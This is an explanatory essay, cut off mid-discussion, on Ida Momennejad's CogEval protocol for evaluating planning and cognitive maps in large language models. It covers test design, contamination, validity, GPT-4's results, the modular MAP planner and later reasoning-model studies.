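# Ida Momennejad on using cognitive-science methods to judge what AI can do

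## What Momennejad argues and where the argument comes from

Ida Momennejad is a cognitive neuroscientist and computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York. She argues that a claim about an AI system's mental abilities, such as planning or working out what other people believe, needs the kind of evidence psychologists expect for the same claim about a person or a rat. Researchers need to define the ability and test it in a controlled experiment, using tasks known to measure it and material that was not in the system's training data, with many variations and repeated runs. A few impressive or embarrassing conversations with a chatbot don't meet that standard.

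Momennejad's argument concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that answer written prompts. Its main statement is the 2023 paper *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, in which Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues introduced CogEval, a protocol for testing any cognitive ability in LLMs, and tried it out on planning.

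### The claims of early 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen other researchers released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4". Artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, but people usually mean a system that can reason and solve problems across many fields, including ones it never trained for. Momennejad and colleagues cite "Sparks" in the opening sentence of their CogEval paper for the remark that LLMs show "apparent competence on some cognitive tasks". They write that this competence led to a surge of studies claiming that LLMs had human-level cognitive abilities. They do not work through the "Sparks" experiments one by one, and are answering a style of argument more than rebutting that paper. Some of the people involved were also colleagues, since Hamid Palangi of Microsoft Research co-wrote both papers, and the CogEval team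 thanks Peter Lee, another "Sparks" author, for early feedback.

Their complaint has four parts. They write that most claims of competence rest on anecdotes, which don't include a count of unrecorded failures. Some researchers test models on questions that may have been in the models' training data. Many leave out control conditions, the comparison versions of a task that would show whether a model got the answer for a reason other than the ability being tested. Many also ask each question too few times.

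The last point matters more for LLMs than for a calculator because an LLM's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. In a Microsoft Research podcast recorded about a year after the project began, Momennejad recalled a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that in a hundred tries GPT-4 finds the correct answer to some problems once and to others thirty times. A single answer, right or wrong, is not enough to distinguish these cases. Her group therefore reported the average and spread over many answers, instead of only the first or best answer, which is what an anecdote would give.

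The authors give no count to support the word "most" in their complaint. They also cite earlier work, by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz among others, that had already given GPT-3 tests from cognitive psychology, so not all the evidence in the field was anecdotal.

Another reason Momennejad distrusts verdicts on general intelligence is that, as she said in the podcast, the concept supplies no criteria: some people say that AI has reached it, some that it is close, some that it never will. She would rather break intelligence into components, such as planning or logical reasoning, and test each. She also called the idea of one system that solves every possible problem "a little bit untenable", partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. That argument seems weak, because the theorem doesn't settle how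 well a single system might do on the problems people care about, which are a small and orderly subset of all possible ones. But the case for testing abilities one at a time doesn't depend on this argument.

### Constructs, and ways to get them wrong

Planning is what psychologists call a construct, an ability that we can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. Fitness is another. We might infer a neighbour's fitness from whether they are out of breath when they reach the fourth floor.

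Operationalization means turning a construct into specific tasks with scorable answers, as when a coach times the neighbour over two kilometres.

Construct validity is the degree to which a task measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a bathroom scale gives an exact, repeatable number but is a poor test of fitness.

A condition is one version of a task, differing from the others in a known way: the same two kilometres, but uphill.

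Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A patient who has memorized an eye chart can read the bottom line perfectly whatever their eyesight, though the chart remains a good test for everyone else. Similarly, a task validated over decades of human research can be invalid for one particular test-taker. This happens easily with LLMs because developers train them on an enormous share of all published text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a 2025 survey, describes the same problem in mathematics, where information leaks from standard public test sets into training sets and genuinely new problems are hard to find. Momennejad and colleagues avoided BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, because OpenAI had flagged it for contamination.

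Momennejad did not invent any of this vocabulary, and others also want to bring it into AI evaluation. A year later, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Microsoft Research, made a broader case in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that measuring the capabilities, risks and impacts of generative AI closely resembles measurement in the social sciences, and they offer a framework for questioning whether a given test is valid.

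### Tolman's rats

The central construct in the CogEval study goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes, which predate computers that could be said to plan.

The behaviourists who dominated psychology in Tolman's day held that animals learn only through reinforcement, so a rat becomes more likely to repeat a turn if it leads to food. Tolman let rats explore a maze that contained no reward, where on the behaviourist account they had nothing to learn. Yet when a reward did appear, these rats quickly found the shortest route to it. Reinforcement cannot explain this, because no move had been rewarded before the food arrived. The rats had evidently learned the layout while wandering about, and this is called "latent learning" because it stayed hidden until they had a use for it.

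Tolman called what the rats had acquired a cognitive map, a term he used in the title of an influential 1948 paper, "Cognitive maps in rats and men". A cognitive map represents how the parts of an environment or task are connected, and an animal can use it to plan. Neuroscientists later found place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which seemed to be part of the brain's mechanism for such maps. That work earned the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

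A cognitive map can represent relationships between people as well as places. Momennejad's example in the podcast is a chain of friends. If Ashley knows Matt and Matt knows Michael, a message can travel from Ashley to Michael through Matt. If Matt and Michael fall out, the message has to take a detour, and if Ashley and Michael become close, it can take a shortcut.

The experiments that followed the first maze result matter more to the CogEval argument than the result itself. Experimenters added conditions that would distinguish a map from a memorized route. They moved the reward, rearranged the connections, opened shortcuts and blocked familiar paths. The first two changes are called revaluation, a test in which a reward or a connection changes and the plan must change with it. If a commuter's favourite bakery moves across town, the goal changes but the streets stay the same. If two bus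 lines swap their last stops, the connections change. A commuter who knows how the city fits together can cope with either change, unlike one who has only memorized "take the number 4".

This gives Momennejad a criterion that applies to any creature or machine. One should credit it with a cognitive map only after seeing it adapt to a local change in its environment. She and her co-authors explicitly take a functionalist view of cognitive ability, on which planning is defined by what it does, so neurons and silicon could both do it. Giving an LLM a test designed for rats would make little sense without some such assumption.

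### What "emergent" means here

The CogEval paper concludes that the LLMs of 2023 showed no "emergent" planning ability, but "emergent" is easy to misread. Much of the machine-learning literature calls an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. The title of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the verb in this sense, as do Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* when they describe opponents who might see systematic generalization as a mere by-product of scale.

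The CogEval paper calls an ability emergent, or "native", if a model shows it out of the box, without added examples, tools or surrounding software. In a second experiment from the same period, Momennejad's group gave GPT-4 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods under strict rules about stacking. When asked directly, GPT-4 solved the three-disk version in 0 to 10 percent of attempts. The researchers then wrote a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly in different roles. One call proposed a move, another predicted where the move would lead and how good that position was, and a third acted as a monitor that accepted the move or sent it back. Momennejad said in the podcast that the success rate rose to about 70 percent. The combined system could therefore plan, at least on this puzzle, but GPT-4 by itself had no emergent ability to do so in her sense of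 the word.

An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not the other. It might appear only in very large models and still depend on worked examples in the prompt, which would make it emergent with scale but not out of the box. It also follows that a negative result under CogEval applies only to the models tested, and later models might do better. Since 2023 it has become harder to say what counts as out of the box, because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. This reasoning comes with the model, so it presumably counts, even though it may do some of what the outer program did for GPT-4.

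### Good at language, good at thought?

In experiments like these, testers see everything an LLM does as text, which is usually very well written. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming that whatever is good at language is also good at thought. Readers tend to assume this because, among people, fluent speech is a fairly reliable sign of a thinking speaker. A 2024 revision of the paper mentions the "sparks" claim in connection with this assumption. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues also warn against the reverse mistake of concluding from an LLM's poor reasoning that it must be a poor model of language.

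Their remedy is to separate two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" and not "is", or that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

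The evidence for the split comes from research on the human brain. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read or produce sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

CogEval is a protocol for testing a model's functional abilities. A model that describes a route through a door that doesn't exist has failed, even if its English is flawless.

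Neuroscientists dispute the division, and it looks less tidy inside LLMs than in Mahowald and colleagues' account of the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five LLMs for the small sub-networks, or circuits, that carry out ten tasks, half of them formal and half functional. Circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with circuits for functional ones, but they also shared few parts with each other, which would be unexpected if the models had a single language module. A different measure did show the split, with circuits for formal tasks performing other formal tasks better than functional ones.

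This mixed result is a limited problem for CogEval, because the protocol needs only the weaker claim that grammar and planning can be scored separately. A more serious worry is that the gap between formal and functional competence has been narrowing. Mahowald and colleagues found LLMs near human level in formal English but patchy in functional competence. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues noted that intensive further training had markedly improved recent models' reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap. The distinction remains a useful guide to what a test should score, but the 2023 description of what LLMs do well and badly is out of date.

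### From human planning to AI

Momennejad came to AI evaluation from research on people. She studied software engineering in Tehran and philosophy of science in Utrecht, earned a doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin, and worked at Princeton and Columbia before joining Microsoft. Profile pages titled *Ida Momennejad* at Microsoft Research and The Transmitter list her current post as principal researcher in reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward.

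Much of the material for CogEval came from Momennejad's human planning experiments, published in 2017 and 2018. In such experiments, volunteers watched sequences of images, worked out how the places in them were connected, and looked for the path with the highest reward. In 2022 she published a rubric for judging whether an artificial agent is human-like, and CogEval followed in 2023. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), with Momennejad as the last author, proposed AlgEval, a programme for finding out which algorithms LLMs learn and use.

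Her most recent statement of the argument is the June 2026 paper with Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind. Momennejad and Raileanu ask which capabilities persist when an experimenter changes a task in controlled ways, for instance by swapping the rewards or the objects' roles. They argue that a capability that disappears after a small change probably depended on the original setting. They compare this to how philosophers tell knowledge from a lucky guess, by asking whether the person would still have been right if things had been slightly different. Tolman's successors ran a similar test on rats by moving the food. Momennejad and Raileanu propose several measures of this persistence but do not report scores for any model.

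## How an ability is turned into a controlled test

Momennejad's group took CogEval's four requirements from *Experimentology*, a textbook by Michael Frank and colleagues on running psychology experiments. The experimenter names the ability being tested, turns it into tasks known to measure it, uses many tasks and collects many responses, and includes conditions that rule out other explanations of the score. Momennejad and colleagues stress that CogEval is a protocol, not a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for ranking models).

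### From a word to a task

AI researchers often skip naming the construct. Wallach and colleagues distinguish the loose idea people have in mind when they use a word from the explicit definition a test needs, and they complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the loose idea straight to a set of questions. One of their examples is mathematical reasoning. The MATH benchmark defines it in terms of problem-solving, and FrontierMath defines it in terms of what AI might contribute to mathematical research, so scores on the two needn't measure the same thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on LLM benchmarks, includes a checklist for avoiding such problems.

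The CogEval study tests two constructs, the cognitive map and adaptive planning. Momennejad and colleagues define adaptive planning as requiring an internal representation of the task's structure. Testing both at once makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model might lack the map, or might have it and search it badly. They also asked models to list which rooms were connected, which helps to separate the two. Their September 2023 preprint also listed a prompt that told the model to draw a text-based map, but they left it out of the prompts in the final paper.

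To meet the second requirement, the group turned the human planning experiments into 15 tasks. Five involve finding a route through an unchanging environment, four involve revaluation, four involve shortcuts and two involve detours.

### How many responses?

Each task could appear on any of six graphs, which are sets of places and the connections between them. The simplest is a lobby with two lines of three rooms. The three most complex have 15 to 21 places in clusters, with many connections within a cluster and few between clusters. The problems also came in three domains, listed in the statistical analysis as numbered rooms, places in no particular order, and people with social ties.

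They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. They used settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 because they saw a case for both low temperatures, which favour precision, and high ones, which might help a model abandon a bad plan. They planned to run every combination 30 times on each of the three OpenAI models and once on each of the others, which they could not query automatically.

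The full design would have produced 6 × 15 × 3 × 3 × 30 = 24,300 responses from each OpenAI model and 810 from each other model. The real number must have been lower. In their supplement, Momennejad and colleagues report between 1 and 30 runs per combination, with a mean of 7.1. The full design would have given a mean of about 11.9, assuming eight models, three with 30 runs and five with one. The number of models is unclear, since the paper lists eight in the abstract, nine in the results table and ten in the methods section. The data were also unevenly spread, and some combinations, such as the simplest graph with unordered places, had too little to estimate an effect. The study was still far larger than the anecdotes it was meant to replace.

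Crossing the factors shows which of them matters. If an experimenter used numbered rooms only on the simple graphs and friendships only on the clustered ones, a drop in the score could come from either change. Momennejad and her colleagues analysed their results with logistic regression, which here treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of contributions from the graph, the domain, the type of task, the model and the temperature. They added interaction terms to capture cases where, for example, friendships are easier than rooms on one graph but harder on another. They correctly note that the method tolerates unequal numbers of runs, though no method can recover the results of a combination that nobody ran.

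Running one prompt thirty times shows how consistently a model answers it, but the runs aren't thirty separate tests of planning, since a model that misreads a sentence once may misread it every time. When there are only two rooms to choose from, repetition soon exposes a model that guesses at random. To detect a model with a fixed habit, such as always naming the option it read about last, the experimenter needs to vary the conditions.

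### Six rooms and two chests

The example printed in full uses the simplest graph. The lobby leads to room 1 and room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The model has to choose which room to enter first to make the most money, and the correct answer is room 2.

A correct answer here is weak evidence of planning. The description gives the whole winning route in order, ending with the larger sum, so a model could simply pick the first room in the passage that ends in "50 dollars". The follow-up prompts therefore change the rooms or the rewards.

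| Version | What changes | Best first room | What a correct answer rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 2 | Consistently choosing the first option |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 | Repeating the old answer, or following a route from the description |
| Reward revaluation | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 1 | Repeating the old answer, or always heading for room 6 |

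The transition version is the more demanding of the two revaluations. The new information concerns only rooms 3 and 4, so the model has to combine two old facts (room 1 leads to room 3, and room 6 has the 50 dollars) with a new one (room 3 leads to room 6). The winning route, 1-3-6, appears nowhere in the text. In the reward version, the winning route is 1-3-5, which the model has already read. A model that stored two complete routes and updated the sum at the end of each would pass the reward version without a map of how the rooms connect, but it would fail the transition version.

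These controls would not catch a model that switches its answer whenever it reads about a change, because the right answer switches from room 2 to room 1 in both versions. As described in the paper, all four revaluation tasks require a new plan, so always switching could help on any of them. An easy fix would be to add a change that shouldn't alter the plan. If room 5 held 20 dollars instead of 100, for example, room 2 would still be the best choice.

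### A question with two right answers

Another problem is that one of the shortcut prompts has two correct answers. A new door in the lobby leads to a new room, room 7, which leads directly to room 6. The model has to say which room from the lobby leads to the path with the most money. Room 7 leads to the 50 dollars, but so does room 2, by the old route, which is still open. The authors describe the condition as one in which the best solution "requires finding a shortcut", so they presumably wanted room 7, even though the question is only about money.

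Their general rule is to score a conversation as the number of correct answers out of the number possible, but neither the paper nor the supplement contains an answer key for this item. If only room 7 counted, a model that gave a literally correct answer lost the point. If both rooms counted, a model could get full marks while ignoring the new door, so the item didn't test shortcuts. Asking for the route with the fewest doors would have avoided both problems.

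The other printed shortcut prompt doesn't have this flaw, because its lobby contains a portal to any room and the best choice is clearly room 6. The reward revaluation prompt has a smaller ambiguity. After finding 100 dollars in room 5, the player finds "the same amount as before" in room 6. This surely means the original 50 dollars, but a reader could take it to mean another 100, which would make the rooms equally good.

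These flaws affect particular items, and the protocol gives some protection against them because no conclusion depends on a single prompt. But running a flawed item 30 times doesn't average out the flaw, so someone has to read the prompts and work out the answers by hand.

### Had the models seen the problems before?

Even an unambiguous item is of little use if it was in the model's training data. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that there was "negligible to no chance" of such contamination. The human experiments had used images and videos, so there was no original text to leak, and as far as the team knew, nobody had written these tasks out as prompts before. They avoided BIG-bench and a GPT-3 planning benchmark that predated GPT-4. Where possible, they set the date to before their own pilot studies. They also referred GPT-4 to a specific figure in one of the papers on the human experiments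 and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, but it failed.

This seems overconfident, because new wording doesn't make a problem new to a model. Route puzzles, textbook exercises on graphs and text adventure games were online long before 2023. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that have the same content as a test question but different wording, which standard filters miss. They searched for such items in the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, then trained models on both natural and artificial examples. When the training data contained these items at realistic rates, scores on other questions from the same benchmark could rise about as much as they did from training on exact copies, or more.

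More favourably for CogEval, they also found that training on items similar but not equivalent to the test questions produced no such gain. So the mazes on the internet wouldn't necessarily have helped GPT-4 with the six rooms, unless some of them had the same underlying problem. Outsiders can't check whether any did, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

GPT-4's failure to redraw the figure is weak evidence too. A model can benefit from a text in its training data without being able to recite it. Also, if LLMs are bad at representing how places connect, as the study's hypothesis was that they might be, GPT-4 might fail to draw the map even if the paper had appeared many times in its training data.

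Contamination normally raises scores, so it might explain a model's success but can't easily explain a failure. It is a bigger problem now than it was in 2023 because all the paper's prompts are online. A test of a current model should use new ones.

Checking a model for contamination afterwards doesn't work well enough to replace this. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three statistical detectors on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 evaluations (60 percent). The most successful detector on small datasets compares a model's responses to the suspect items with its responses to similar items that it certainly hasn't seen. It worked when such items were available, but gave false alarms when the two sets differed in other ways. It also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least a thousand texts for the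 final comparison, whereas CogEval has only 270 combinations of graph, task and domain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that even brief further reinforcement learning can hide the traces that most detectors look for. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that text-matching detectors become less reliable when the wording changes, and that no detector can guarantee that a test will stay out of future training data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that the best basis for trusting a benchmark is still an open record of the model's training data.

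### Live competitions as a remedy

An alternative is to make sure that the questions are new. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. The CogEval prompts would count as leaked during the first pilot study under this rule. Sculley and colleagues accept that nobody can exactly reproduce a test that can't be safely reused, but they would give up reproducibility for results they can trust.

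In the competitions they favour, many teams attempt a new task at the same time, and the organizers can run the submitted models on machines without network access. In some cases the answers don't exist yet. In CAFA 5, a 2023 competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before any laboratory had determined them. The organizers of the Konwinski Prize freeze the submitted programs for three months, then test them on software problems that people reported in the meantime.

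Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their case that published tests go stale is strong. However, competitions solve only part of the problem of testing cognitive abilities. A ranking on fresh problems shows which system did best, but not whether it did so by planning. Competitions can also contain giveaways, as Sculley and colleagues admit. In one, entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organizers had added to real telescope recordings. The code for the artificial signals used a different numerical precision from the recordings, which was enough to identify them. A revaluation test in which the answer always switches has a similar flaw. Organizers also can't use isolated machines to test commercial models that their owners offer only over the internet.

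Their recommendation to replace fixed tests with repeatable procedures fits CogEval better. An experimenter could generate new graphs, names and rewards for each study but keep the conditions the same, so the comparison between conditions would still mean the same thing. This would prevent a model from remembering the answers, although a developer could still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

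### From exploring rooms to reading about them

New and unambiguous prompts might still measure something different in a model from what the original tasks measured in people. The volunteers saw one place at a time, had to work out the layout from experience, and were tested only after they had shown signs of learning. An LLM gets a written description of the layout before the question. It doesn't have to explore or remember anything from one session to the next, but it does have to understand the text, which the volunteers never had to do.

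Momennejad and colleagues became more cautious about this difference. In the preprint, they wrote that their approach "sufficiently addresses" it. In the final paper, they dropped this claim and added that they had no human baseline for the text version, so a comparison with people on the same prompts would have to wait for future studies.

They also write that comparing LLMs with people was not their goal, but a human baseline would still have helped them check the questions. If half of a group of attentive adults had answered "room 2" to the shortcut prompt, they would have known that the prompt was at fault. Without such a check, it is hard to say how many of a model's errors come from bad planning and how many from confusing prompts.

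A model's score can depend heavily on how a problem is written down. *SpatialBench* (2026) gave several small LLMs the same kind of maze in different formats. One, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 86 percent of five-by-five mazes written as a sequence of symbols, but only 34 percent of those laid out as a visual grid. Someone who had used only the grid would have concluded that the model was bad at mazes. CogEval varies the graph and the domain, but its printed examples are all prose stories, so format would be worth adding as a factor.

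Wallach and colleagues hold that validity always depends on context, and that researchers need to examine it again whenever they use a test in a new setting. They warn against naively transferring tests designed for humans to AI systems. On this view, the human experiments gave Momennejad's group a good reason to choose these tasks, but they can't by themselves establish that the tasks are valid for LLMs. Momennejad's group comes close to assuming that they can when it writes that the human experiments offer "established construct validity".

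Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity for which further evidence would help. Face validity means the test looks reasonable, and content validity means it covers the important parts of the definition. CogEval does fairly well on both, apart from the flawed items. Hypothesis validity means the scores fit what people already know about the ability, for example that longer routes are harder to plan. CogEval's one-, two- and three-step tasks allow that check. Convergent validity means the scores resemble those from other validated tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they differ from scores on tests of something else, such as reading comprehension. Predictive validity means the scores predict something outside the test, such as whether a model can plan a delivery round. The CogEval study offers little evidence on these last three. The seventh kind, consequential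 validity, concerns what happens when people use the test and act on its scores.

There is some evidence that convergent validity can fail when human tests are given to LLMs. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 human cognitive tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with human data from the original studies. They grouped the tasks by the abilities the tasks are supposed to share, but these groups predicted the models' scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. If planning tasks behave the same way, a model's score on one may not be a good predictor of its score on another, even if people's scores on the two are correlated. No single task could then represent the ability, which is a good argument for CogEval's third requirement.

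The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) requires the least evidence from studies that only describe an LLM's behaviour and the most from those that use an LLM to explain how human thinking works. CogEval is closer to the low end because its aim is functionalist and it doesn't claim that LLMs plan as people do. Some of the test's validity comes from the logic of the tasks and needs no human data. Neither a person nor a model can solve the transition revaluation task by repeating a route from the description, because the description doesn't include the winning route. Human data would matter more for interpreting failures, where a tester has to know whether the model couldn't plan or had trouble with the prompt.

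## What the planning results showed and what may be concluded from them

GPT-4 had the best average score in the 2023 study, but it did much worse when it had to look further ahead. Momennejad and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 got 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores don't describe current models, but they still show how the group got from its data to a conclusion about planning.

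| Task | GPT-4's mean score |
|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 |
| Path to the largest reward | 0.58 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 |

GPT-4's 0.21 on policy revaluation is hard to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for what to do from every position, which is more than a single path. But the paper's one-line descriptions of policy revaluation and reward revaluation are nearly the same (the rewards change and the model needs a new plan), so they don't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on one than the other.

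Scores near 0.5 are also hard to interpret. In the six-room problem, guessing randomly between rooms 1 and 2 would score 0.5, but guessing would score lower on graphs with more choices. The published scores are averages over all the graphs, with no chance level given, so it's unclear how far GPT-4's 0.60 on transition revaluation is above guessing.

### What changed the scores

The group's regression predicts whether a model will answer correctly, adding one factor at a time. A chi-squared statistic measures how much each factor improves the prediction, with higher values meaning a bigger improvement. The graph helped most (3,432), followed by which model was answering (2,358) and the type of task (2,080). The domain, such as rooms or friendships, had a smaller but still clear effect. The statistic for temperature was 1.28, below the average of about 2 expected for a factor with no effect.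 The factors also interacted, so a model could handle detours well on one graph and badly on another.

These statistics probably overstate the certainty, since they count repeated runs of a prompt as separate tests. But the effect of the graph is too large for this to explain. Dividing the graph's statistic by thirty would still leave 114, and the threshold for significance is about 11.

The structure of the graph, and how much of each route the prompt spelled out, seem to have affected the models' performance more than the number of places did. The models did worse on a tree with 7 places than on parallel lines with 12, and worse on 15 places in three clusters than on 16 places in four clusters with better links between them.

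The paper reports these results rather carelessly. The statistic for domain is 304.06 in the text but 458.74 in the regression table. The text gives 11 degrees of freedom for every main factor, while the table gives between 2 and 7. The confusion over the number of models also affects the regression, since the table's figure of 7 implies eight models, but the results table also includes Pythia-20B, which the abstract omits. The caption of the results table explains how to read "ARI scores" that match "Leiden". These terms come from a different task, finding clusters in a network, and the table contains no such scores.

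The table's "standard errors" also look like standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores rather than the uncertainty of the average. For example, Google's Bard has a mean of 0.25 and a reported standard error of 0.50 on two-step paths, and 0.50 is exactly the standard deviation of one success in four attempts. None of these mistakes would reverse the finding that performance was uneven, but they make the details hard to check.

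### Invented doors, long ways round and loops

GPT-4 did worst on graphs with dense clusters. When the researchers asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it succeeded in 0 of 30 runs at temperature 0, and in at most 10 percent of runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. We can conclude little from this difference, because a model that succeeded 5 percent of the time would still fail thirty times in a row about one time in five. Also, a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time, so the thirty failures are closer to one failure than to thirty independent ones.

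The models made three types of error. Sometimes they invented a connection between two places, which happened in over 20 percent of GPT-4's four-step plans. Sometimes they took an unnecessarily long route, even to a neighbouring place, and sometimes they went in a loop.

The models made these errors even though they did well when the researchers asked them to list which places were connected. They had apparently extracted the right information from the prompt but didn't use it reliably to produce a route.

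### Does uneven success mean no planning?

Momennejad and colleagues expected readers to ask why they denied that LLMs could plan when some of the scores were high. They argued, roughly, that a planner can build a route out of single connections, so it shouldn't depend on having read the whole route beforehand. The models seemed to depend heavily on having read it. On the simple graphs, the prompt described every route from start to finish, and after a change the model had to alter only one step. On the clustered graphs, the prompt gave only single connections, and the models failed in the ways just described. The successes might therefore have come from remembering routes in the prompt and altering them, which doesn't require a cognitive map.

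The results are evidence against a general planning ability in GPT-4, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't plan at all. To solve the transition revaluation problem by patching, a model still has to combine old connections with new ones, which is a small piece of planning. A weak planner that loses track when there are many options would also do well on short routes and badly on dense clusters, so the uneven scores don't show whether GPT-4 had a partial ability or none.

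People perform unevenly too. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* sets out to explain both the successes and the pitfalls of people solving the Tower of Hanoi. If someone failed a hard puzzle, we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't plan. Momennejad's group could reply that the type of error matters more than the number of errors, and that an adult who had just listed the doors correctly would rarely walk through one that wasn't there. This seems plausible, but it remains a guess without a human baseline on the same prompts.

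The study's own data support a further objection. When the researchers added a prompt to reason step by step, scores on the ordinary shortcut task rose to 1.00, from 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5. If general advice to reason produces a perfect score, the model must already have been able to find the answer in some sense. But with the same prompt, GPT-4's score on shortcuts with a teleportation portal fell from 0.54 to 0.50, and the older model davinci-003's score on ordinary shortcuts fell from 0.49 to 0.09.

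In their preprint, Momennejad and colleagues also explained search methods to GPT-4. Breadth-first search checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on, which guarantees a shortest path when all steps count equally. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before turning back. Both explanations helped GPT-4 find paths within a cluster. When the destination was one cluster away, only the breadth-first explanation at a temperature of 0.5 helped, and only slightly.

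Momennejad and her co-authors respond to all such improvements by saying that they were testing what a model does unaided. This is reasonable to test, and it matters to anyone who plans to use a model without special prompts, but it makes the conclusion narrower than "LLMs can't plan". One preprint version, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval*, had "No Emergent Planning" in its title. The final title drops these words, and in the final discussion the authors limit their denial of planning to more complex graphs.

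### A planner made of several GPT-4 calls

If GPT-4 could recognize an invalid move when asked about it separately, a program might be able to combine this skill with others. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) presents such a program, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). Its parts are modelled on functions of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that people rely on to plan.

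MAP, the program behind the Tower of Hanoi result that Momennejad described in the podcast, uses separate calls to GPT-4 to propose, check and evaluate moves. One more call sets an intermediate goal, and another decides whether it has been reached. The program looks two moves ahead and picks the most promising option. The Monitor, the part that checks moves, corresponds to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to detect conflicts.

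The Tower of Hanoi suits this work because it is also a route-finding problem. Three disks on three rods have 27 possible arrangements, and each legal move connects one arrangement to another. Mondal and colleagues disguised the disks as numbers in three lists and varied the starting position to make it harder for GPT-4 to rely on remembered solutions. GPT-4 alone solved 11 percent of the three-disk problems and 2 percent of the four-disk problems, while MAP solved 74 and 24 percent. Of the moves GPT-4 made alone, 30 percent were invalid with three disks and 50 percent with four. MAP made no invalid moves with either. Momennejad gives the same three-disk solution rates in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a talk on the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

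The comparison with 11 percent overstates MAP's advantage, because MAP's parts also received worked examples. GPT-4 with two worked examples and no other help solved 46 percent, so the architecture itself added about 28 percentage points, using about 43 calls per problem. Removing the Monitor cut the success rate from 74 to 27 percent, which suggests that checking moves was the most important part.

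MAP also did well on the clustered CogEval graph, finding 95 percent of four-step paths. On reward revaluation, however, it averaged 48 percent, slightly below the 54 percent that GPT-4 achieved with worked examples alone. In one run, MAP failed 6 of 24 three-disk problems, and in 5 of these it still looped back to an arrangement it had already visited. Even so, MAP's results support the view that GPT-4 had some of the components of planning but was bad at coordinating them.

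### When a long answer looks like a failure to plan

By 2025, developers were training LLMs to reason at length before answering, and small versions of the Tower of Hanoi were no longer hard for these models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes at least 31 moves. But they argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough.

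Their study, done at Apple, followed much of Momennejad's advice. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the rules, collected 25 answers per model at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

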